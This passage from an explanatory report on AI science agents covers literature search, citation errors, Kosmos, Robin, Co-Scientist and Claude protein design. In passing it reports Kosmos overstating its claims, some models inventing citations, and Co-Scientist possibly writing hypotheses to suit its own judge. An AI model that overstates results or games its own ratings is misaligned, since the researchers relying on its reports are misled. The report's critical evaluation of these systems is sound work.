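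Searching also made the citations more reliable. Among citations to real papers with abstracts, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time when the model answered from memory, 5% with the single search and 7% with the full agent. A program that only checks whether a cited paper exists would have accepted all of these mistaken citations. The benefit of searching may shrink as models improve. With two of the three newer models that Sun and Peng tried, the full agent's lead over answering from memory was small enough to be due to chance.

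### What literature agents miss

Agents that have to find their own sources miss many papers that experts consider relevant. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested whether seven "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write a cited report, could find the 19 original studies behind the main table of a 2006 review. The review covered how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, 53.7% on average, though individual runs ranged from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison Scientific's literature agent found 29.5%.

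Other tests produced even lower figures. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 20.92% of the papers that experts had cited. Newer agents reached 25.14% in a re-test, mainly by listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises a test in which René Bekkers of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam asked fifteen search tools to find 48 known replications of research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third, and all fifteen together found only half. Longer prompts with explanations and examples didn't help.

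These figures partly depend on what counts as a relevant paper. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) shows that researchers often cite papers for reasons other than their topic, so an agent that misses some of a paper's references hasn't necessarily searched badly. It also reports that following citation links from paper to paper found about ten times as many of the cited papers as a plain search. Bekkers's test is less open to this objection, because it is fairly clear whether one study replicates another.

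Agents miss relevant papers both when searching and when choosing which results to keep. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that had inspired a piece of research, and about half of those papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. The agents also dropped many that did appear. Of the inspiring papers that a standard search tool ranked in its top 100, one type of agent kept only 57% in its own top results and another kept only 48%. More searching would help agents find the missing papers but would not stop them from dropping papers they had already found.

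Paywalls are another obstacle. Of the real papers that Romanov and colleagues' agents cited, 37% were not free to read, so an agent without a subscription would have had to rely on their abstracts or on other papers' descriptions of them. Edison's agent cited mostly free papers (91%), which may be one reason it missed so many studies from the 1980s and 1990s. Publishers can offer access to their own collections. Elsevier's LeapSpace draws on more than 20 million peer-reviewed articles and books, according to *Elsevier Expands LeapSpace™ with New Agentic Capabilities* (2026). But access alone doesn't make a search accurate, since up to 70% of LeapSpace's results in Bekkers's test were false positives.

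The rate of invented citations varies greatly between models. In the heart-muscle test, 27 of the 60 different papers that Qwen3.7-Plus cited did not exist, and another 31 had errors in details such as the authors or year. GLM-5.2 invented 20 of the 69 it cited. The other five agents, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Edison, invented none.

Models extract data much more accurately when a person has already chosen the papers. Given 18 of the original studies and detailed instructions from an expert, GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the values and experimental conditions correctly. When the agents also had to find the studies, none got more than 40% right. Even with the papers supplied, the seven models tested made more mistakes about context than about numbers. They got the main measurements right about 99% of the time, but only 81% of the time did they correctly identify which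 preparation of the protein the researchers had measured.

A harness can catch some of these errors by repeating the extraction. On a separate task about reporting standards, Romanov and colleagues ran each model five times. When all five answers agreed, they matched the human reviewers 93% of the time, but when the answers split three to two, the majority answer matched the reviewers only 55% of the time. Asking five different models worked better than asking one model five times. A lead agent could therefore send split cases to a person or a new sub-agent and accept unanimous ones with more confidence.

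### Asking a database for exact records

Some searches have an exact answer. A virologist might need every Ebola genome collected from people in Africa between two dates, and a list with most of them may not be good enough.

Luebbert, a computational biologist writing for Anthropic, reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 tried three times, with the same prompt, to collect Ebola sequences from the early months of the 2014 West African epidemic. The correct number was 266, but the agent found 106 in the first run, 15 in the second and 5 in the third.

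Her team then used the sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. The complete set gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the agent's sets gave 1922, which any expert would reject. But the set of 106 gave April 2014, a plausible date that was wrong because the agent had missed the sequences from Guinea.

Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, tested six systems on 120 such queries. Without special tools, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct number of sequences in 16.9% of its attempts, while GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the six, did so in 91.3%. Agents often stopped partway through a long download or applied a filter incorrectly, and they did much worse when a query had more than three or four filters. The database was also inconsistent. Three influenza sequences from Korea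 had nothing in the location field and "Asia" in the region field, so "Korea" appeared only in the name of the virus.

The researchers then gave the agents *gget virus*, a program that turns a query into a fixed series of steps. It applies as many filters as possible before downloading, retries failed downloads, applies the remaining filters itself and logs what it did. It is *deterministic*, so the same query to the same version of the database always returns the same records. With this tool, accuracy rose to between 90.0% and 99.7%, and the older models were nearly as accurate as the newer ones.

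Most of the remaining errors came from the agents. Some received the correct records and then incorrectly filtered them again. GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool in 25 of its 360 runs, despite being told to. The test somewhat favours the tool, because the same team built both and took the correct answers from the website whose behaviour the tool copies. Luebbert expects that models may soon manage these searches without help, but argues that a fixed tool would still be cheaper and easier to audit.

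This approach works for questions that a program can express as filters. In the disease example, an agent could use such a tool to list every approved drug that acts on a given protein, but it could not determine from a database whether any of those drugs would help patients.

### Tracking a field after the first search

A literature report starts to go out of date as soon as the search ends. To keep it current, a system has to repeat its searches on a schedule and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

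Suppose the report on disease X recommends a drug because of two trials, and a journal later retracts one of them. A weekly tracking run would repeat the saved queries, keep only the new papers, and check whether any journal had retracted a paper the report cites. It would then find every conclusion that depends on the retracted trial, including the drug's place in the ranking, and reconsider each one. The system can do this only if it has stored the link from each conclusion to its sources. Otherwise it has to start the whole report again.

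Most of the systems described so far answer a question once and stop. Anthropic's Research feature works this way, as did the first version of Kosmos. MagTrace searches many times within a run and checks for retractions, but it starts each run with only the material's name and doesn't update earlier answers.

A few newer systems continue to track the literature. According to *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026), the current version of Kosmos can email a user about relevant new papers a day after it has answered, but this is not the same as revising the answer. The system described in *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to full tracking. It has annotated more than 300 papers on AI agents for computer graphics and keeps the notes and supporting passages from one run to the next. It can add new papers and revisit old annotations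 as evidence accumulates.

AI tools are particularly weak at handling retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, state whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did all of this correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research did not do so for any, possibly because they relied on out-of-date databases.

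*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Thelwall and colleagues had a small ChatGPT model write 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers. None of the reports mentioned the problem. The paper proposes scoring AI scientists on how they handle retractions:

*R = 1 − (retracted papers cited without a warning) / (papers cited in support of a claim)*

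A report would score 0.95 if one of its 20 supporting citations was to a retracted paper and carried no warning. Retractions are rare, so a system that ignored them might still average about 0.998. The score is therefore most useful on topics with a history of fraud or dispute.

### Why combining is harder

A person can check a claim extracted from a paper by finding the passage it came from, but a conclusion that combines several papers often has no such passage. Suppose one sub-agent finds that patients with disease X have high levels of a protein, and another finds that an approved drug lowers it. The lead agent might conclude that the drug could treat the disease. That conclusion could be wrong even if both findings are correct, because the protein might be a result of the disease and not a cause.

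Better searching and more reading don't necessarily solve this. For three materials in the MagTrace test, later research had replaced an older magnetic order. On the hardest of these, the full agent ranked the current order above the old one in only two of six runs, while the model that read only abstracts did so in all six. Three materials are too few to estimate a reliable rate. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports a similar weakness on SciNetBench, a test based on 18 million papers, where systems scored below 20% at finding papers by how they relate to each other.

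A run that reads 1,500 papers of 6,000 words each takes in about 12 million tokens, sixty times the context window that Anthropic described in 2025. No agent can see all of that text, and if each sub-agent reports only to the lead agent, the sub-agents don't receive one another's findings.

One solution is a *shared record* to which every agent writes its findings. The system consults this record before it assigns the next tasks. An agent studying a drug can then use what another agent learned about the protein without reading the same papers. *ScholarStack* (2026) keeps such a record in three layers. The bottom layer holds individual findings and the conditions under which they apply, the middle layer organises them, and the top layer holds syntheses. Agents can reuse all three layers on later tasks, but they check new papers against the original evidence.

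The record makes it easier to trace a conclusion to its sources, but if one agent records a false finding, every later agent may build on it.

### One Kosmos run

Kosmos relies heavily on a shared record, which Edison calls a *world model*. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the system, which always ran unattended. A scientist gave it an objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes.

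In each cycle, Kosmos started up to ten tasks in parallel. Some went to an agent that wrote and ran analysis code, others to an agent that searched the literature. Kosmos added summaries of their results to the world model, then used it to propose tasks for the next cycle. A run lasted up to 12 hours and often took 20 cycles. The average run included 166 analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which produced 42,000 lines of code and covered 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos wrote three or four reports, citing a paper or a piece of code for each statement.

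One run used data from an experiment in which researchers activated brain cells that regulate body temperature in mice. This cooled the mice and protected their brains from injury, but the protection disappeared if the researchers kept the mice warm. Kosmos received measurements of the chemicals in the brains of 17 mice (cooled, warmed and untreated) and had to identify which changes might explain the protection.

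Kosmos first checked that the groups were comparable and rescaled the data. It then compared the groups and found the largest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw materials for nucleotides had decreased and the finished products had increased, which suggested that the cells were recycling old parts. Meanwhile, a literature agent found papers showing that cells use this recycling to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen.

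Kosmos also considered whether the cells might be making nucleotides from scratch. It ruled this out after finding no strong correlation between the ingredients and the products. The data didn't justify that conclusion, because they came from a single moment and couldn't show how fast either process was running.

Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers, who had not yet published it. Nine of the fifteen chemicals that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the researchers' top fifteen, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. This is good evidence that Kosmos could competently analyze a well-prepared dataset, but not that it could have done the whole project, because the researchers had already designed the experiment and collected the data.

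### How accurate the reports were

Mitchener and colleagues gave expert scientists 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again.

The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

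| Type of statement | Supported | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the results, did much worse than the others. There were only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tended to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones, and the evaluators found that it often overstated its claims.

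The overall figure can make the reports seem more reliable than they are. Kosmos made about 25 claims for each discovery it wrote up, so at this rate around five claims per discovery would be wrong, probably including some of the conclusions that readers care about most. The company also chose the three reports itself, though it describes them as representative. Graders checked whether statements were true, but not whether Kosmos had chosen the right questions.

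### Whether a run equals months of work

Edison said that one Kosmos run could do about six months of a scientist's work. This estimate came from a poll of seven beta users, according to the company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). Each user supplied an objective, received the results and estimated how long it would have taken to reach the same conclusions. The average was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

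The company supported this with a calculation that assumes a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. At that rate, 1,500 papers take 375 hours and 166 analyses take 332 hours, for a total of 707 hours, or about 4.1 months at 174 hours a month.

This calculation measures all the work Kosmos did, including work that wasn't needed. A scientist who knows the field wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question. The hours Kosmos spent on useless ideas count the same as the rest, and Rodriques and Hinks say it often went down "rabbit holes", especially in longer runs.

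They also point out that Kosmos reproduced three findings that had each taken people about four months. This is better evidence, although they acknowledge they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on each finding. For one of the three, the original paper was already public when the companies trained the models Kosmos used, so the models may have learned the answer.

None of these estimates subtracts the time people spend preparing the data and checking the reports. Edison often ran Kosmos several times on the same objective to see which directions it would take, and each run was priced at $200 at launch. For one of the seven published discoveries, the team ran 35 cycles, judged the report from cycle 8 more coherent, rewrote its titles and summaries by hand, and had Kosmos generate a final report from them.

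The claim is believable as a description of how much analysis fits into a run, but it doesn't show that a scientist who uses Kosmos will finish six months earlier. Testing that would require giving similar scientists the same question, some with Kosmos and some without, and measuring how long they took to reach a result they trusted.

### The radiation-biology test

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They checked whether the genes Kosmos had chosen did better than genes picked at random.

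The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. For the five repair genes Kosmos had named, the correlation across the four cell types with complete data was weak and negative, at −0.40. Nusrat and Nusrat then drew 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 75.6% of them had a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative. The data therefore did not support the hypothesis, although it had sounded reasonable.

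The second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with that response, and 34% of random genes did at least as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

The third was a set of twelve genes that might predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In a standard test on 248 patients, a higher score on these genes went with a higher risk of recurrence (p = 0.007). That test only shows whether the genes predict recurrence at all, and many genes in a tumour do, because their activity reflects how fast the cancer is growing. Compared with 5,000 random sets of twelve genes, the Kosmos set was in the top 2% at ranking patients by risk, but 37% of the random sets showed at least as large a difference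 in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore called the result uncertain.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it appears, because the test used the same data that Kosmos had analysed. In any dataset, some genes will be in the top 0.4% by chance, and a system that searches thousands of genes is likely to find them. Measurements from new cells would be a much better test.

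The random comparison is still a useful check because it needs little compute and no laboratory. A harness could run it automatically on every set of genes an agent proposes.

### What Edison changed in 2026

In February 2026, Edison replaced its literature agent with one that can also read the figures in papers, according to Edison Scientific's *Agents* page. In May it rebuilt Kosmos, which had treated every request as a major investigation. White and colleagues recall that when someone asked about taking two allergy tablets in one day, the old version built a complex model of how the body processes the drug.

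The new Kosmos is a single agent that writes code and starts sub-agents as needed, for example to run ten literature searches at once. The sub-agents work on separate virtual computers but share a file system. White and colleagues now define its world model as the agent's predictions about how experiments will turn out. The 2025 paper presented the world model mainly as a way to share information between agents.

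The largest change is that scientists can talk to Kosmos during a run, correct it and receive updates, so the product has moved away from unattended runs. Rodriques (2026) announced in *Building AI-Native Biopharma* that the drug company Incyte would use it in its research and that others would have to apply for access. Academics had been getting 650 free credits a month. They instead received a single grant of 2,000 credits for Edison's other agents and the old Kosmos, enough for ten runs of the old Kosmos. The 79.4% accuracy figure applies to that old version, and neither of the May announcements gives a figure for its replacement.

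## Choosing and testing hypotheses about a disease

Kosmos works on data that scientists have already collected. Finding a treatment also takes new experiments, and a laboratory can test only a few of the ideas that a language model produces in an afternoon. A system that looks for treatments therefore has to choose which ideas to test.

### How Robin chose its drugs

FutureHouse published most of Robin's steps, including the prompts. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues gave the system the name of one disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is the main cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries (*Robin*, 2025).

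Robin began by writing general questions about the disease and sending them to Crow, an agent that searches the literature and writes short summaries. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Crow then wrote a report on how to study each one with an *assay*, a laboratory test, in this case one that measures what a drug does to cells in a dish.

A separate model compared the ten reports in pairs and chose an assay of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells swallow and digest the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells. This process, *phagocytosis*, weakens with age, and more so in people with macular degeneration, so Robin looked for drugs that strengthen it.

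It reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 existing drugs. Falcon, an agent that writes longer reports, set out the case for each drug and its drawbacks, and the judging model compared the drugs in pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs. To save time, the program picked 300 of them at random and used the results to estimate a strength *p* for each drug, under what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

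*P(drug 1 beats drug 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)*

If one drug has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, the judge should prefer the first in 75% of comparisons. The program looks for the strengths that best fit all 300 results, so it can rank two drugs that the judge never compared directly.

OpenAI's o4-mini proposed the drugs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them. The team asked experts to compare some of the drugs, and a third model turned their choices into the judge's prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. When the same pair of drugs came up again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%.

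So the judge imitates experts fairly well and is more consistent than they are, but it could still be consistently wrong about which drugs work. The team would have to test high-ranked and low-ranked drugs side by side to find out, and the preprint reports no such comparison.

Robin started as an agent that chose its own steps. It nearly always chose the same ones in the same order, so the team rewrote it as a fixed pipeline.

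### Two rounds of experiments

People did all the laboratory work. In the first round, they tested Robin's five top-ranked treatments, one of which combined two compounds. They grew ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human retinal pigment cells, and exposed them to each treatment for an hour. Control cells received only DMSO, a solvent. The team then added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, waited three hours, and used a machine to measure the glow of individual cells. Robin had suggested fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what retinal pigment cells swallow in the eye, but the team used beads because they had them available.

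Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, wrote the code to compare the drugs with the control. Finch first had to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and scientists often disagree about exactly what to exclude. Its answers also vary from run to run, so Robin can start ten separate analyses of the same data and look for a consensus.

The drug Y-27632 stood out. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin proposed measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. The pump might explain part of the drug's effect, but the experiment didn't test whether the cells needed the pump to swallow more beads.

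Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with the control in Finch's analysis, but a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase.

The two analyses differ greatly on the project's main result. Ghareeb and colleagues describe them as similar, apart from one extra step in the human version that made little difference, so the cause is unclear. The paper that followed in *Nature* in May 2026 gives a 1.89-fold increase, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). This is close to the human figure. Both analyses found that the drug helped, but someone relying on Finch alone would have expected an effect about four times as large.

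The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 is also weak. Ghareeb and colleagues tested each drug at a single dose, usually the highest they found in earlier papers. For ripasudil this was 100 micromolar, five times the dose of Y-27632. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

The 2025 preprint includes a second candidate, KL001, in a list of doses but doesn't discuss it. In a 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) explain that KL001 should increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. They know of no earlier proposal to treat the disease this way, and nobody has given the drug to people. KL001 may therefore be the more original idea, but the update doesn't give the size of its effect.

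The number of drugs that failed is also unclear. The preprint reports five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, while the announcement says the team tested ten in the first round. The preprint's list of doses covers 20 treatments, which would fit ten in each round. One good result from 20 attempts is less impressive than one from 15, though either would be reasonable for such a cheap experiment.

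### From "novel treatment" to "potential treatments"

In 2025, the team said in the preprint's abstract that it had identified "a novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration, and FutureHouse used similar words in its announcement. The evidence at that point came from one cell line in a dish. In the same abstract, the team more fairly called ripasudil a "promising therapeutic candidate".

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the *Nature* paper, refers only to "potential treatments" that would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The evidence had also improved by then. Rodriques and colleagues report confirming results in primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue and are usually more like cells in the eye than a cell line that laboratories have grown for decades.

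Robin's idea was new in a limited sense. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, and one paper Robin retrieved reported that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Robin connected this work to the dry form, which Ghareeb and colleagues believe nobody had done before. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, didn't seem troubled by critics who found the idea obvious. "Everyone can debate how obvious it was," he told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, adding that what mattered was whether it eventually helped patients.

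Ghareeb and colleagues count 22 years between the key insight about ketamine and its use for a new purpose, and 13 years for the drug KarXT. If agents can find such overlooked connections sooner, they can be useful without discovering new biology.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist puts more effort into criticising and rewriting its ideas before anyone tests them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe a lead agent that assigns work to six kinds of specialised agent:

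- The *Generation* agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
- The *Reflection* agent reviews each hypothesis. It breaks the idea into assumptions and checks each one separately.
- The *Proximity* agent groups similar hypotheses and finds duplicates.
- The *Ranking* agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
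- The *Evolution* agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The new versions enter the tournament and the originals stay in it, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
- The *Meta-review* agent looks for problems that keep recurring in the reviews and adds advice to the other agents' instructions. It also writes the final overview.

For example, if reviewers sometimes notice that a proposed brain drug can't get from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent can tell them to check this every time. The agents learn only through the text in their instructions, so the models don't change.

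The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Suppose two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*. The expected score of the first is

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))*

and after the match its new rating is

*A + K(S − E)*

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating. Gottweis and colleagues don't give their value of *K*, so this example uses 32, a common choice in chess.

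A new hypothesis rated 1200 competes against one rated 1400. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while the other falls to 1376. If it loses, as expected, it drops by only 8 points.

Elo uses the same mathematical model as Robin, with each hypothesis's strength equal to 10^(rating/400). Robin fits all its results together at the end, while Elo updates ratings after each match, which suits a tournament where new hypotheses keep arriving. The Ranking agent gives the leading hypotheses longer debates and tends to match similar ideas with each other.

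A model within the system decides each match by picking the hypothesis that sounds better, with no outside standard like the rules of chess to determine the winner. Gottweis and colleagues tested whether higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct using GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. They were, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but research questions don't have known answers, and a model that can recognise a correct exam answer may not be able to predict the result of an experiment.

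On 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing time. The same system wrote and judged the hypotheses, so part of this rise could come from learning to write hypotheses that it rates highly. On 11 goals, human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from first to fourth. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

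Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a newer version that spends most of its computation verifying hypotheses and can search databases such as ChEMBL. In May 2026, the company said it would start giving individual researchers access within weeks.

### What happened in the leukaemia and liver tests

Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists received 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five to test, including some that already had supporting evidence. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

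In a second, more demanding test, the system had to propose drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in cells. Experts took the three highest-ranked candidates that met this condition: nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide. Only KIRA6 worked. It halved the cells' survival at a concentration of 13 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line, but at 517 and 817 nanomolar in two others. This wide range suggests the drug might help some patients much more than others. Co-Scientist rated the idea as moderately novel, because researchers had already tried blocking the same enzyme in this cancer with other compounds.

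Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but harm healthy cells just as much. In the 2026 *Nature* paper, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug*. The 18-fold difference probably applies to the most sensitive cells, so the safety margin for the other cell lines may be much smaller.

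For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of fifteen top hypotheses, each about a different drug target. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring in *organoids*, small clusters of liver tissue grown from human cells. One of these drugs already had US approval for another condition.

| Test | Who chose what to test | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, some earlier evidence | Cancer specialists, from 30 suggestions | 5 drugs | 3 |
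| Leukaemia, no earlier evidence | Experts, from the top of the list | 3 drugs | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | Experts, from 15 hypotheses | 3 targets | 2 |

Four of the eight leukaemia drugs worked in cells, but Gottweis and colleagues didn't compare them with drugs that the specialists had chosen without the system, or with drugs chosen at random, as Nusrat and Nusrat did with Kosmos's genes. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of the success came from Co-Scientist, how much from the people who selected from its list, and how much from leukaemia cells being easy to kill.

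### Did earlier papers already contain the answer?

Another test of Co-Scientist used a question whose answer researchers had already found but not yet published. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes José Penadés saying that his team chose a problem they had already explored in the laboratory.

The problem concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA found in bacteria that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They spread in virus-like particles, for which they make their own shells but need tails from *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail largely determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Penadés's team wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs appear in very different species, and found that they use tails from many kinds of phage.

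Google's team gave Co-Scientist a one-page document with some background and two earlier papers. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the unpublished result. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, written by the biologists, assesses the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some of the others prompted new research in their laboratories, though this doesn't mean those ideas were correct.

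The dispute is about how much of the answer was in those papers. Co-Scientist received the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails. When that paper was published, the researchers thought the elements could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found the right answer partly because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés has acknowledged that every piece of the answer was already public, and he credits the system with putting them together.

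There is no sign that the system saw the unpublished result, and it did not need to see it to succeed. But the test was easier than Google's comparison of two days with a decade of research suggests. People had already found a good question, selected the two most relevant papers, and done the experiments that made the 2023 paper possible. A better test would use many unpublished results and let the system find the relevant papers itself.

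Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a commentary on the two *Nature* papers, thinks both systems' successful hypotheses mostly recombine known facts. He considers it an open question whether the systems can go further.

### Designing proteins with Claude

Robin and Co-Scientist choose from existing drugs. An agent can also design new molecules, and a laboratory can test hundreds of these designs at once. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports on campaigns to design *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking it.

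Before the work began, people selected the targets, wrote instructions of about 30,000 tokens, collected papers on protein design and supplied the computing power. Claude also relied on specialised models that other scientists had built to design proteins and predict their shapes. During the work, people approved requests for network access and code execution and kept the infrastructure running, but gave no scientific advice.

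Claude then chose where on each target to attach a binder, ran the specialised models, improved the results over several cycles and selected up to 30 designs per target in each campaign. It had to check that its designs were original. Anthropic's staff sent the finished designs to Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, which made and tested the proteins.

Adaptyv didn't know which Claude model had designed which protein. It measured binding at five concentrations and repeated each measurement. About 95% of the designs produced a usable protein, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound their target. For 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design bound. The team excluded a 16th target because it clumped together and gave unclear results. Counting it as a failure would make the result 14 of 16.

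| Campaign | Time and computing limit | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours, 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |

The last campaign did best, but this doesn't prove that concentrating on one target helps, because the single-target sessions could also use nearly three times as much computing power per target. In the first two campaigns, 14 targets shared 12,500 GPU-hours, or about 900 each (a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the specialised chips that run these models).

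The total of 14 targets also combines all the campaigns. Mythos Preview failed on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded. Nothing worked against maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to attach to.

Anthropic compares its results with a typical success rate of 10% to 15%, but that figure comes from other people's work on a different mix of targets. Adaptyv's public design competitions allow a closer comparison. Against a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's single-target designs succeeded, compared with 3.7% of competitors' designs. The best Claude design also bound more tightly than the winning entry. Claude's best designs beat the winners of five of six competitions. The exception was the competition for a protein from the Nipah virus.

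Most of the targets were common test cases, so Claude could have learned from published successes. To reduce this problem, Anthropic included two targets from Adaptyv's most recent competitions. On one of them, 15-PGDH, Claude's best binder needed a concentration of 33.4 nanomolar to occupy half of the target, compared with 1,700 nanomolar for the best earlier design. This is strong evidence that Claude can run protein-design software as well as specialists do.

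It gives less evidence about whether Claude can learn from experiments, because Claude never saw the laboratory results and couldn't use the failures to design a second batch. Robin did use its results to choose a second batch, though with far fewer candidates. Adaptyv wants future agents to submit designs, receive measurements and choose the next batch themselves.

### The 950-agent search and who found it first

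In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses. They store short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences and use enzymes to cut any DNA that matches. Scientists have adapted CRISPR into a widely used gene-editing tool, so they are very interested in similar systems.

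The agents found an unusual pattern of repeated DNA in the genomes of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. The discovery was a promising place to look for a tool, but wet-lab tests would have to show whether the enzymes could do anything useful.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. Hunt reports in the CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which the team had discussed with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

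Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

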